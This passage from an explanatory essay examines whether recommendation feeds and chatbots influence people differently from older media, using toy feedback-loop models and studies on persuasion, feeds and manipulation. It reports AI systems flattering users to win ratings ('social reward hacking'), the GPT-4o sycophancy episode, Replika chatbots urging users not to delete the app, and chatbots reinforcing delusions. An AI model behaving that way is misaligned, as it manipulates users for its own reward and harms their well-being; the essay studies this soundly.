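Christiano also doubts that the features critics usually complain about are distinctive to algorithms. Algorithms are opaque, but so is the way a campaign team designs its adverts. Algorithms rely on watching people, but canvassers have long noted which voters support their candidate and reminded only those voters to go to the polls. And an algorithm doesn't have to exploit mental weaknesses, since it could show people opposing views instead. For Christiano, the remaining differences are of degree: the size of the data, the precision of the targeting and the speed. Christiano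 thinks these could make manipulation worse but might also help to reduce it.

An experiment on persuasion supports the view that speed is a difference of degree. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18,978 conversations in which AI systems competed with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and championship debaters. The AI systems won, apparently because they supplied more information faster. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, experts who had practised with a coaching tool could tie with it. The restriction changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show how much each mattered.

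Some writers think hypernudges also require new moral ideas, because liberal political theory can't account for the power they exert. Sætra and Mills disagree in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology* (2022), arguing that the old idea of negative liberty, or freedom from interference, already covers psychological interference, which can be both coercive and manipulative. If they are right, a hypernudge can wrong Ruth for the same reasons a slower influence can.

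None of this rules out a threshold in speed, beyond which the outcomes change.

### How a stronger push can change the outcome

The earlier model of Asha's and Tom's taste for cookery videos can show how such a threshold might arise. This is again only an illustration with invented numbers. Each person now has a resting taste of 0.5, and the rest of life pulls them back towards it:

new x = x + a(u − x) + k(0.5 − x)

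As before, x is the person's taste and u is the share of cookery they see. The strength of exposure is a, which the earlier version fixed at 0.1, and the strength of the pull back is k.

Under the sharpening rule, a small lean in taste produces a lean about twice as large in the feed, so someone whose taste is at 0.51 gets a feed with about 52% cookery. The gap between the feed and her taste then equals her taste's deviation from 0.5. Exposure adds a times this deviation and the pull removes k times it, so each step near 0.5 multiplies the deviation by 1 + a − k.

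When k is 0.12, the deviation dies out if a is 0.1, because the factor is 0.98, and grows if a is 0.2, because the factor is 1.08. The table compares this with a broadcast in which everyone sees 60% cookery.

| Exposure | a | After 20 steps (Asha / Tom) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening feed | 0.1 | 0.468 / 0.532 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Sharpening feed | 0.2 | 0.331 / 0.669 | 0.25 / 0.75 |
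| Broadcast | 0.1 | 0.545 / 0.545 | 0.545 / 0.545 |
| Broadcast | 0.2 | 0.562 / 0.562 | 0.563 / 0.563 |

Doubling the strength of the broadcast moves both people slightly further in the same direction, but doubling the strength of the sharpening feed makes two people who used to end up in the same place end up far apart. Unlike the fixed broadcast, the sharpening feed has a tipping point, where a equals k. Just past that point the separation is modest, and if a is 0.13, Asha and Tom end at 0.4 and 0.6.

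The action rate matters because *a* is the push per step. If a step is a day, showing Tom twice as many cookery videos a day might roughly double *a*, while *k*, which depends on the rest of his life, stays the same. That could carry him past the tipping point, though the extra videos will do less if he gets bored. If the push and the pull both became twice as fast, he would end up in the same place sooner.

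The update rate affects how fast Tom's deviation grows, but not the tipping point. Suppose the service keeps an estimate of Tom's taste, moves it only a tenth of the way towards his real taste at each step, and bases the feed on that estimate. The tipping point is still where a equals k, because even a slow estimate catches up with a taste that has stopped moving. With a at 0.2, Tom's deviation still grows, but eventually by about 1.8% a step instead of 8%, so it doubles in about 38 steps instead of 9. Slower updating gives Tom and his friends more time to notice, but if nobody does anything, he still ends at 0.75.

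Speed by itself is therefore a difference of degree. When a loop also exaggerates people's leanings, a higher action rate can produce a new pattern of outcomes, which is a difference in kind in the threshold sense. Whether a real feed is past its tipping point depends on how strongly it pushes its users and how strongly the rest of their lives pulls them back.

British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a rough idea of how quickly a shift in political opinion fades. They measured the effect again after a month, and if it had faded at a steady rate, it lost about 3% of its remaining size each day. A taste in videos may fade faster or slower.

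### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether the effect of covert persuasion builds up over ordinary chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

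Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users. A week earlier, Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) had argued that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but that there is no evidence of this outside them.

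The experiment is good evidence against the idea that many small pushes must eventually add up to a large one. They may fail to add up because opinions fade. If opinions drift back by 3% a day, a steady push reaches about four fifths of its final effect within eight weeks, and continuing it for years would add little. This assumes that the whole effect fades, and any part that doesn't could keep accumulating.

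Fading could also make the open conversation look stronger by comparison, since the researchers presumably measured its effect before it had time to fade. If the effect faded as in the British experiments, about 8 of the 21 points would remain after a month, still far more than 1.

But the experiment doesn't show whether spreading the arguments out weakened them. People who rarely discuss economic policy would have encountered few covert arguments, whereas the open conversation was devoted to persuasion. To isolate the effect of pace, researchers would have to give people the same arguments either in one sitting or over eight weeks.

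The covert chatbot also pushed people away from the view they already held, whereas a sharpening feed gives people more of what they already lean towards and uses their response to decide what comes next. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether such loops have a tipping point. It also concerns opinions about a policy, which people may hold more firmly than a taste in bedtime videos.

A shift of 1 percentage point can matter when a system reaches many people. Across 10 million users, about 100,000 more people would give a different answer. The same is true of a broadcast with an equally small effect.

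### Feedback-loop tightening

Chatbots might connect observing a person, adapting to her and influencing her again more closely than feeds do. In October 2026 Li and colleagues proposed the term "feedback-loop tightening" for this closer connection. They present it as a hypothesis about what the design of chatbots makes possible, and give four features that make it plausible.

Besides generating new replies, a chatbot can interpret what people tell it. If Ruth skips a lecture on caffeine, the feed has to infer why, but she might tell the chatbot that lectures make her feel guilty. If the user has memory switched on, the feedback loop can continue from one session to the next. Because people use the same assistant for work, shopping and emotional support, what it infers in one setting can affect its advice in another.

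These features affect different rates. Interpretation helps the system update after a single sentence, and use across many parts of life raises the action rate. Generation may make each reply more effective, which would increase a in the model. All four features could also help Ruth, for instance if the chatbot remembered that she wanted to stop using her phone at eleven.

Li and colleagues add that tightening may make the loop harder to see from outside. Unlike a public post, which anyone can inspect, a tailored conversation is visible mainly to the user and the company. Reviewers who read a sample of replies without the earlier conversations could miss how the system reuses an old assumption, which would delay outside correction as the loop speeds up.

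The evidence on memory is limited. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), from Princeton University, reports preliminary results from 167 ChatGPT users in five American states. Each user's account received the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Turning memory on changed the slant of the answers by 0.16 standard deviations more than ChatGPT's ordinary variation between runs, so memory affects what people read, at least slightly. The answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance. The audit didn't test whether the answers then changed the users, a change that would complete the loop.

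Longer studies of chatbot users have had mixed results. Li and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees too readily, affected how people sought advice and how satisfying they found real-world social contact. They also cite a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the type of chatbot and conversation people were given had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Neither result establishes that a tighter loop has stronger effects than a looser one.

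### Capping the change

If the danger lies in how far and how fast a system moves people, one answer is to limit both. Kanwal and Tran propose such a limit, which they call bounded influence. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The distance between the two at time t is Δ(t). The system must satisfy two conditions:

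- Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step
- the sum of Δ(t) over all steps ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran's first condition limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any one time. They describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but it would allow a system to move the person the full distance in a single step. The second condition counts how long a gap lasts as well as how large it is, so a gap of 0.05 that persists for 20 steps uses 1.0 of the budget B.

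Limiting the gap between Tom's taste with the feed and his taste without it is more useful than limiting how fast that gap widens, at least in the worked model. Without any feed, his taste drifts back to 0.5. With the stronger sharpening feed, where a is 0.2, the gap widens by less than 0.01 at every step, so a speed limit of 0.01 would never stop the feed. A limit of 0.1 on the gap itself would stop it at the twelfth step.

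The proposal compares expected preferences, so it can miss the pattern that the tipping point produces. Suppose someone starts at 0.5 and chance decides which way she first leans. Under the stronger feed, she is equally likely to end near 0.25 or 0.75. Her expected taste is still 0.5, the same as without the feed, so the measured gap is zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would avoid this.

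A company would also have to estimate preferences that it can't observe directly and predict what they would have been without its product. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline and the sizes of the limits open. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences already involve serious harm, such as addiction. A cap on the amount of change applies equally to good and bad changes, so a cap strict enough to protect Ruth from the feed might also rule out an app that taught her to prefer a dark room.

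## Reciprocity

Ruth and the system influence each other, and a cap limits only what the system may do to her. The mattress advert stays the same however she reacts, but her feed fills with rain videos because she has watched them before. This two-way influence is the most obvious structural difference between a learning system and a single broadcast.

When people call a relationship reciprocal, though, they often mean more than that. They may have in mind any of the following:

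- two-way influence, where each side causes changes in the other
- comparable power, where each side can affect, refuse or leave the other on roughly equal terms
- mutual accountability, where each side can demand an explanation from the other and have a wrong put right

Mutual influence, equal power and accountability can occur separately. A lodger and her landlord influence each other every day, but their power is unequal because only the landlord can change the locks. A bank has far more power than its customer, but the customer can complain to an ombudsman who can order the bank to pay her.

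Ruth and her feed influence each other, assuming the feed did change her taste, but their power is unequal. She can change the feed's estimates of what she will watch, but not the reward the company chose for it. A ranking program also can't give reasons or make amends, so she would have to take any complaint to the company. The company can hold her accountable more easily, by suspending her account if she breaks its rules.

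*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) describes a similar imbalance with chatbots that have memory. After 500 exchanges, a user is talking to a meaningfully different chatbot than she was after 10, partly because of what she has told it. But other people decide when to update the model, what it may discuss and what it costs, and she may never learn that one of their decisions made it feel different.

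### People who adapt to people

Two-way influence is much older than computers. A salesman in a mattress shop sees Ruth wince at a price and shows her a cheaper model. A confidence trickster hears doubt in her voice and waits a week before mentioning money again. A therapist who isn't following a manual drops an exercise that made her anxious. A friend notices she is tired and suggests morning walks instead of late films. After a month, Ruth prefers the walks.

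| Who adapts to Ruth | Power compared with hers | Whom she can hold to account |
|---|---|---|
| Salesman | Knows more about mattresses, but she can walk out | The shop, usually under consumer law |
| Confidence trickster | Much greater while she believes him | Nobody, unless the police find him |
| Therapist | Greater, within professional limits | The therapist, through an employer or professional body |
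| Friend | About equal | The friend, face to face |
| Video feed | Greater, because the company sets its reward and rules | The company, with difficulty |

The trickster is the strongest counterexample to the claim that two-way influence is new. He adapts his approach to one victim, reacts within seconds and creates the desire he then exploits. This kind of deception is also common. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites British police figures of £94.7 million in losses from romance fraud in one year. If mutual adaptation alone made an influence different in kind, the trickster and the friend would both belong in the same category as the feed.

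The friend also differs from the feed because Ruth can change what the friend wants, and the friend may come to care about Ruth's sleep for its own sake. Like the trickster, a feed with a fixed reward changes its tactics while its aim stays the same.

Media companies and their audiences have long adapted to each other too. Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, notes that as early as 1957 researchers were describing how journalists adjust to their audiences. Trilling contrasts the slow loop between a newspaper's quarterly sales and its editorial line with the fast one between a TikTok user and the app's algorithms. Many such loops correct themselves, for example when a reader gets bored with similar articles and goes elsewhere.

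Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, likewise accept that librarians, friends and television adverts have always influenced people's choices. They argue that recommenders have magnified the pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity of this influence. They call the resulting forms of influence unprecedented, but "magnified" suggests a difference of degree. To establish a difference in kind, one would have to show that these increases together produce something new.

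### Personal influence on a mass scale

In *Mass Interpersonal Persuasion* (2008), BJ Fogg argued that software had begun to combine a salesman's ability to adapt to each customer with an advert's ability to reach millions. Facebook had recently let outside developers build applications for its site, and users were passing these on to their friends. Fogg listed six components of this kind of persuasion, including distribution through friends, a rapid cycle and measured impact, and said that no earlier system had brought all six together. He ranked the result as the most significant advance in persuasion since radio.

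In Fogg's example, the personal element still came from people. Someone might try an application because a friend had sent it, while the software delivered the invitation and counted the results. A chatbot can supply the personal element itself, so it combines adaptation with mass reach more closely than Facebook's applications did.

Personal conversation and mass reach are both old, but combining them can have new effects. Suppose a chain of shops employed a million salesmen who shared one memory. Each conversation would look like an ordinary sale, but any salesman could use what another had learned an hour earlier. The chain would also lose almost nothing if a customer walked out. Mass reach would therefore make power less equal between the chain and its customers, even if no single salesman became more persuasive. How much this matters depends on how much the shared memory helps, and the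 experiments on political persuasion found that adding a personal profile helped only slightly.

### Wants that form within a relationship

Kirk and colleagues are more concerned with what happens when someone feels she has a relationship with an AI. They describe three features of close human relationships: what each person does affects the other, neither could be replaced without changing the relationship, and past exchanges influence later ones. A relationship with a chatbot that remembers its user and acts for her could seem to have all three. A feed may draw on as much information about her, but most people don't feel close to one.

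On their account, whether the AI feels anything in return is largely irrelevant, because the user is affected by what she perceives. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple chatbot that followed basic rules. His secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

Engineers who try to make an AI do what its user wants have usually assumed that the user's preferences are stable and independent of the AI. Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI can change both what the user wants and how she judges the AI's behaviour. For example, a chatbot might make a user want more reassurance and also lead her to rate reassuring replies more generously. Her high ratings would then be poor evidence that the chatbot was serving her well.

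The term "social reward hacking" describes an AI using social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise its short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. For example, an AI might flatter users to earn good ratings. Replika companion chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Training an AI for approval or longer conversations could produce such behaviour even if nobody intends the harm.

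The argument is mainly conceptual, and Kirk and colleagues say that surprisingly little empirical research has studied how AI shifts people's preferences. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people grew closer to the chatbot, but personalisation didn't noticeably speed this up, which gives some reason for caution.

The AI's lack of feeling may also matter more than Kirk and colleagues allow. A friend who has upset Ruth can feel ashamed and decide to stop. If a chatbot can't feel shame, Ruth loses one of the ordinary ways people hold each other to account.

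### Training the feed

Users can choose their behavior to influence what a system recommends. Ruth, for example, may skip a video she would enjoy because she doesn't want many more like it. Suppose the video is worth 3 to her now, but watching it would lower the value of her next five videos from 2 to 1 each. Watching gives her 3 + 5 = 8 in total and skipping gives her 0 + 10 = 10, so she skips it. A system that treats every skip as dislike would wrongly record that she dislikes the video.

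Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave like this. They gave 750 participants a music player and different accounts of how it learned their tastes. Participants told that it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons on 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for those told that it mainly tracked listening time. Separately, the researchers told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. That half pressed the buttons more often and skipped more songs within five seconds, apparently to give the player more to learn from.

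The songs didn't actually depend on what participants did, so the experiment isolates the person's side of the loop. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they deliberately influenced the services they used in daily life, and some kept separate accounts for different moods.

Efforts to steer a recommendation feed can work. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok with automated accounts. One account watched every cooking video, and cooking soon made up 44.5% of its feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then copied the first account's history into new accounts to compare reactions from the same starting point. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not Interested". TikTok puts that option behind the share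 menu or a long press, where some users may never find it.

The researchers next had some of the skipping accounts start watching again. The topic returned in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. It returned less often when accounts had used "Not Interested". A quick return suits someone who has changed her mind but is bad for someone who is trying to give up gambling and has a weak evening, and the feed receives the same signal from both.

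Ignacio Siles and colleagues call this two-sided process "mutual domestication", a term the anthropologist Roanne van Voorst discusses in *Redefining intelligence* (2025). People fit recommendations into their daily routines, while the platform works to turn them into ideal consumers. Ruth has made the feed a sleep aid, and the company has gained someone who watches every night. Both have adapted, though not necessarily on equal terms.

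Training the feed gives Ruth some control over what she sees, but the company decides which signals count and can change them without telling her. *PILOT* (2025) notes that users often can't observe how their actions affect later recommendations. Other tools let people filter or rearrange a feed, but *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) points out that these tools can work only with what the platform has already selected. Users also have to keep adjusting them as their interests change, which few people want to do for something they use to relax.

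Even perfect control over the feed wouldn't give Ruth control over how her preferences develop. If the feed followed her instructions exactly, it would now strengthen her taste for rain videos at bedtime, because she would base those instructions on preferences the feed had helped to form.

### Evidence that influence runs in both directions

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) created a feedback loop in stages. They showed 50 people groups of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The human answers were inconsistent, so favouring the more common answer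 helped the program predict them. A program trained on answers that were accurate apart from the same small bias didn't exaggerate it.

New participants then judged each group of faces before seeing the program's answer. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they started working with the program, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last block of trials. Participants who saw another person's answers instead of the program's showed no reliable change. People also picked up less of the bias when the researchers told them that the program was a human.

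In another of the experiments, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so the loop can spread good judgement as well as bad. The researchers also tested the widely used image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%.

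In the face experiment, one group of people influenced a program, and the program influenced a different group. The program learned nothing from the second group, so no person and program changed each other. The experiments also measured judgements about faces, not preferences. They are good evidence that the parts of a loop can amplify a bias, but weaker evidence about how one user and her feed change each other.

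A field experiment on the social network X comes closer to everyday life. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The study had 4,965 participants (Scimex, *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*). Switching users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted their opinions in a conservative direction. The paper reports that they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Because priorities are rankings, this result is closer to a change of preference than those of most persuasion studies.

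Moving people from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had already led them to follow conservative activists, according to Nature Asia. People normally continue to see posts from accounts they follow in a chronological feed, so the algorithm's influence lasted after it was switched off, through their own choices of whom to follow. This may also explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found little political effect from switching the algorithm off, since the participants had already been using it.

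It is less clear that the algorithm's adaptation to each user caused the shift. The algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and average opinion moved in one direction. A broadcast with the same slant might have shifted opinion the same way. Researchers could test this by adding a third group whose members all see the same slanted selection.

### Why few studies measure the whole loop

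In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (2023), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani describe a loop in which a user's engagement changes what the platform shows her, what she sees changes what she thinks, and what she thinks changes what she engages with. Showing that the complete loop exists requires evidence for all three links. They found some evidence for each, though the effects were often small. But different studies had measured different things, so the combined results didn't show that the links formed a single loop.

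Part of the difficulty is practical. Automated accounts like those in the TikTok study can record what a platform shows but have no opinions to survey, while surveys of people can't record what each person saw last month. The companies have detailed records of recommendations and clicks but rarely make them public. Pedreschi and colleagues add that the available data usually show what people chose, but not what the system had just recommended or when the company last retrained it.

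The link from opinions to engagement is especially hard to test, because an experimenter would have to deliberately change what people think and then watch what they click. Many studies are also too short. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works on collaboration between people and AI systems. Only seven involved adaptation by both the people and the AI, and only 11 followed people beyond a single episode.

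Stray and colleagues suggest testing each link in a separate experiment, with real users and the same measures throughout. To study Ruth's taste, for example, researchers could use a browser extension to play rain videos in the background on some people's accounts and record how their recommendations changed. In another experiment, they could add rain videos to people's feeds and later ask those people how they would most like to fall asleep.

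### A loop through many users' ratings

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

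The loop in this case ran through the model's shared weights. If Ruth gave a soothing reply a thumbs-up, her rating could slightly change the replies that strangers received, and their ratings could change the replies she received. Users helped produce a model that many of them disliked. People may enjoy a flattering reply when they rate it but still object to a chatbot that flatters them constantly.

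The episode shows more clearly how users can change a system than how the system changes users, since nobody measured users' preferences over those few days. In 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that overly agreeable replies increased people's trust in an AI and their preference for it, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. If people come to prefer agreement, they will probably rate it more highly, and a model trained on those ratings will agree with them more.

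Users also had more power together than any of them had alone. Their complaints helped get the update withdrawn within days, and OpenAI published an explanation. But the company chose how much to explain, and outsiders couldn't check its account of the cause.

### A loop within one conversation

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two closely connected people come to share. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues propose that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. Suppose a man types that his neighbours may be watching him. A chatbot that tends to agree treats this as plausible and suggests what they might be looking for. He takes this as confirmation and states his suspicion more firmly, and the chatbot bases its next reply partly on that firmer statement. Dohnány and colleagues argue that people with mental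 illness are at greater risk, because they may be isolated or less able to test their beliefs against reality.

Each step is plausible, since chatbots adapt to the conversation so far and many agree too readily. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, a model that argued for a conspiracy theory made people believe it more, though the researchers had instructed it to persuade them. A friend who heard the man's story every night might worry and call his family.

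The evidence that this loop causes delusions is still weak. It consists largely of reports about individuals, which can't show whether a chatbot started a delusion, worsened one or attracted someone who was already becoming ill. So many people use chatbots that some will, by coincidence, become psychotic while using one. The reports also can't show how common the problem is. Delusions are beliefs rather than preferences, although they can bring new preferences, such as a wish to avoid one's family and talk only to the chatbot.

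Researchers couldn't ethically encourage delusions to test the idea, but they could study conversations that patients agreed to share and check whether a patient's conviction tended to rise after the chatbot agreed and fall after it disagreed. They could also recruit healthy volunteers who have a mild suspicion, such as that a colleague dislikes them, give each either an agreeable chatbot or one that asks for evidence, and measure how sure they are a week later.

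## Whose aims the influence serves and by what standard it is judged

The confidence trickster and the friend both adapt to Ruth for weeks, but the friend wants her to sleep well and the trickster wants her money. The aim an influence serves and the standard people use to judge its success may therefore matter more than how the influence works. Philosophers have mostly approached this by asking which influences count as manipulation.

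### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her decision. Persuasion offers her reasons and coercion leaves her only one sensible option, and both usually happen in the open. Lying is a special case of manipulation, as when someone gets a partner to clean the house by falsely saying that the partner's mother is coming to visit.

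By this definition, a nutrition label isn't manipulative. Putting salad at eye level plausibly is, though Susser and colleagues say the benefits may justify it. They also think information technology is unusually well suited to manipulation, because it can record people's weaknesses and change what each person sees in response. But how a soft-drink advert works can also be hidden from millions of people at once, so hidden influence doesn't distinguish learning systems from mass advertising.

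Manipulation may not have to be hidden. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, point out that many of our weaknesses affect us just as much when we know about them. For example, someone can know why the next video starts by itself and still watch it.

### Influence that nobody intended

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that standard definitions of manipulation require an intention, which is hard to find in a feed. In Graff's example, Alice uses a social media site whose algorithm has learned that users like her tend to click on concert adverts in the evening, after seeing photos of their friends at parties. The photos make Alice feel that her life is dull, and when an advert then appears, she buys tickets.

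It is unclear who intended to exploit Alice's mood. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions, and companies control their public statements too carefully for those statements to be good evidence of intent. Each employee can plausibly deny having intended the result, and it would be at least as controversial to attribute the intention to the algorithm. Yet intention seems to matter in ordinary cases. If Alice's friend Brandon had invited her to the concert at that moment, her decision might have been no more rational, but nobody would accuse him of manipulating her, because he didn't know how she felt.

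Graff therefore proposes a different test, under which influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. This makes it a kind of negligence, like exposing people to asbestos, which wrongs them even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular person's cancer. For Graff, autonomy requires people to act for good reasons and to make decisions that fit their wider commitments. Alice had meant to spend her evenings learning French. One concert doesn't threaten that plan, but months of evenings like this one might end it.

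Graff's test does not require guessing at anyone's state of mind, but it does require evidence that the risk is real. The dangers of asbestos are well measured, whereas Graff gives examples of how feeds could undermine autonomy and acknowledges that the research on social media and self-esteem is somewhat inconclusive. The test also applies to older influences, since a television campaign designed to make viewers feel unattractive could put their autonomy at risk just as predictably. Graff argues that algorithms add to the risk because they detect passing moods and exploit them without restraint, which would make them different in degree from older influences.

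### Why the influence occurs

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson offer another account of manipulation that doesn't require intentions in "Manipulative machines", a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They propose that a behaviour manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence her, or others like her, in the way it does. For example, a woman who sends lavish presents to neglectful relatives may be manipulating them without consciously meaning to, if she sends them partly because such presents make people feel guilty. Mud on a pavement may frighten a superstitious passer-by who mistakes it for a crack, but it can't manipulate anyone, since its tendency to frighten people isn't part of why it is there.

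Suppose the mattress company tested two television adverts and broadcast the one that made viewers more anxious about their old mattresses. That advert meets the condition because it is on the air partly for the anxiety it causes. Ruth's sleep therapy also meets it if researchers kept an exercise in the manual because it changed how earlier patients felt about lying awake. So does the feed, which shows Ruth videos of rain partly because they have kept her, and people like her, watching. Mr B.'s new love of Johnny Cash doesn't meet the condition, because his doctors didn't choose the settings of his brain stimulator to produce it.

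Something can meet the condition without being manipulation. Pepp and colleagues suggest combining the condition with an account of bad influence, such as influence that worsens someone's beliefs, desires or emotions in a way that is typically against her interests. An advert that creates an exaggerated fear of sleeplessness does this, but an exercise that calms such a fear doesn't. Whether the feed does it depends on how the rain videos affect Ruth. The test therefore explains what a feed has in common with a carefully tested advert, but gives no reason to think they differ in kind.

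Graff doubts that the test works for learning algorithms, because often no one can explain why they produced a particular output. But people might be able to apply the test without knowing how the algorithm works. Engineers could stop rewarding the feed for viewing after midnight, retrain it, and see whether it still offered Ruth storms at one in the morning. If it didn't, the original feed probably offered them partly because of their effect on late-night viewing.

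### An argument for a difference in kind

A more promising argument starts from how a company decides whether its system is any good:

1. The company judges the system by how satisfied people are.
2. The system can change what satisfies them.
3. The system learns from their changed responses.
4. Its success therefore no longer shows that it served them.

Ruth would have rated a night of rain videos poorly in September, but in December she rates one highly. The company can't tell from her ratings whether the feed got better at matching her preferences or her preferences shifted toward what it showed her.

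The first premise is often false, because many companies measure what people do rather than how satisfied they are. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) criticises researchers for typically testing recommenders on whether they can find items that users had already found, which doesn't show whether they could find better ones. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so systems trained on behaviour favour them. If that is right, a company could draw the wrong conclusions from its figures even if nobody's preferences changed. Lerman recommends asking users about their considered preferences. This would help with the problem of relying on behaviour, but it would also make the first premise true, and a system that can change what Ruth wants can change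 her answers to a survey.

The second premise is plausible, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Some people refuse recommendations to protect their original preferences, and *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites a psychological theory that people drift back to those preferences anyway. The premise also applies to advertising, so it doesn't distinguish learning systems. Galbraith's dependence effect was a complaint that companies create the wants they satisfy.

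The third premise distinguishes the feed from a single broadcast but not from a series of campaigns, because an advertiser that revises its adverts also learns from people it has influenced. The argument mostly doesn't apply to clinical protocols, because the first premise mostly doesn't hold for them: researchers choose the outcome in advance and don't replace it with the treatment's popularity. The argument still partly applies when the outcome is the patient's own opinion, since a treatment such as brain stimulation can alter the patient's judgement.

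The third premise matters because a system that learns will tend to repeat whatever raised its score, including any change in its users that made them easier to satisfy. The errors in judging the product by its users' satisfaction then build up in the company's favour. Even without the third premise, if one advert made people easier to please, their satisfaction would be poor evidence that the product had improved, but that would be an accident.

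A loop can also weaken the link between success and quality without changing anyone's taste. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people listened to songs by unknown artists, with the songs ranked by earlier participants' downloads. Songs with a few early downloads moved up the list, where more people noticed them. A song's popularity varied widely between otherwise identical groups, and its quality, which the researchers measured separately, poorly predicted its popularity.

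The conclusion is only that success is poor evidence of benefit. The system may still have done people a great deal of good, like the teacher in Hayek's poetry example. The argument also doesn't apply if the system can be judged by a standard it can't change. For example, the video company could ask new users how much sleep they want and later check how much they are getting. Even if the feed changed Ruth's mind about sleep, the company could still compare her sleep with her original answer.

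The argument therefore identifies a difference in kind between influences that can change the standard they are judged by and influences that can't. This difference doesn't depend on whether the influence is new or old. A long-running brand campaign can change the standard it is judged by, and a sleep app that learns can have a fixed goal.

### Why earlier and later preferences disagree

Using a fixed goal protects Ruth from having her standard changed for her, but it also disregards any good reasons she may have found for changing her mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In a standard model of a learning system, the system acts, the world changes and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ. Each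 action can change θ as well as the world, so the same action can earn a different score later.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob doesn't believe the theories and would score each showing at −100. A single showing converts him, after which he would score each one at +100. The table compares three showings with three days of being left alone, which score 0.

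| Whose judgement counts | Score for three showings | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the time of each showing | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Convert him |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Convert him |

A recommender that adds up clicks as they happen roughly follows the first rule. Carroll and colleagues compare the third rule to training a chatbot on people's ratings of answers they have already read.

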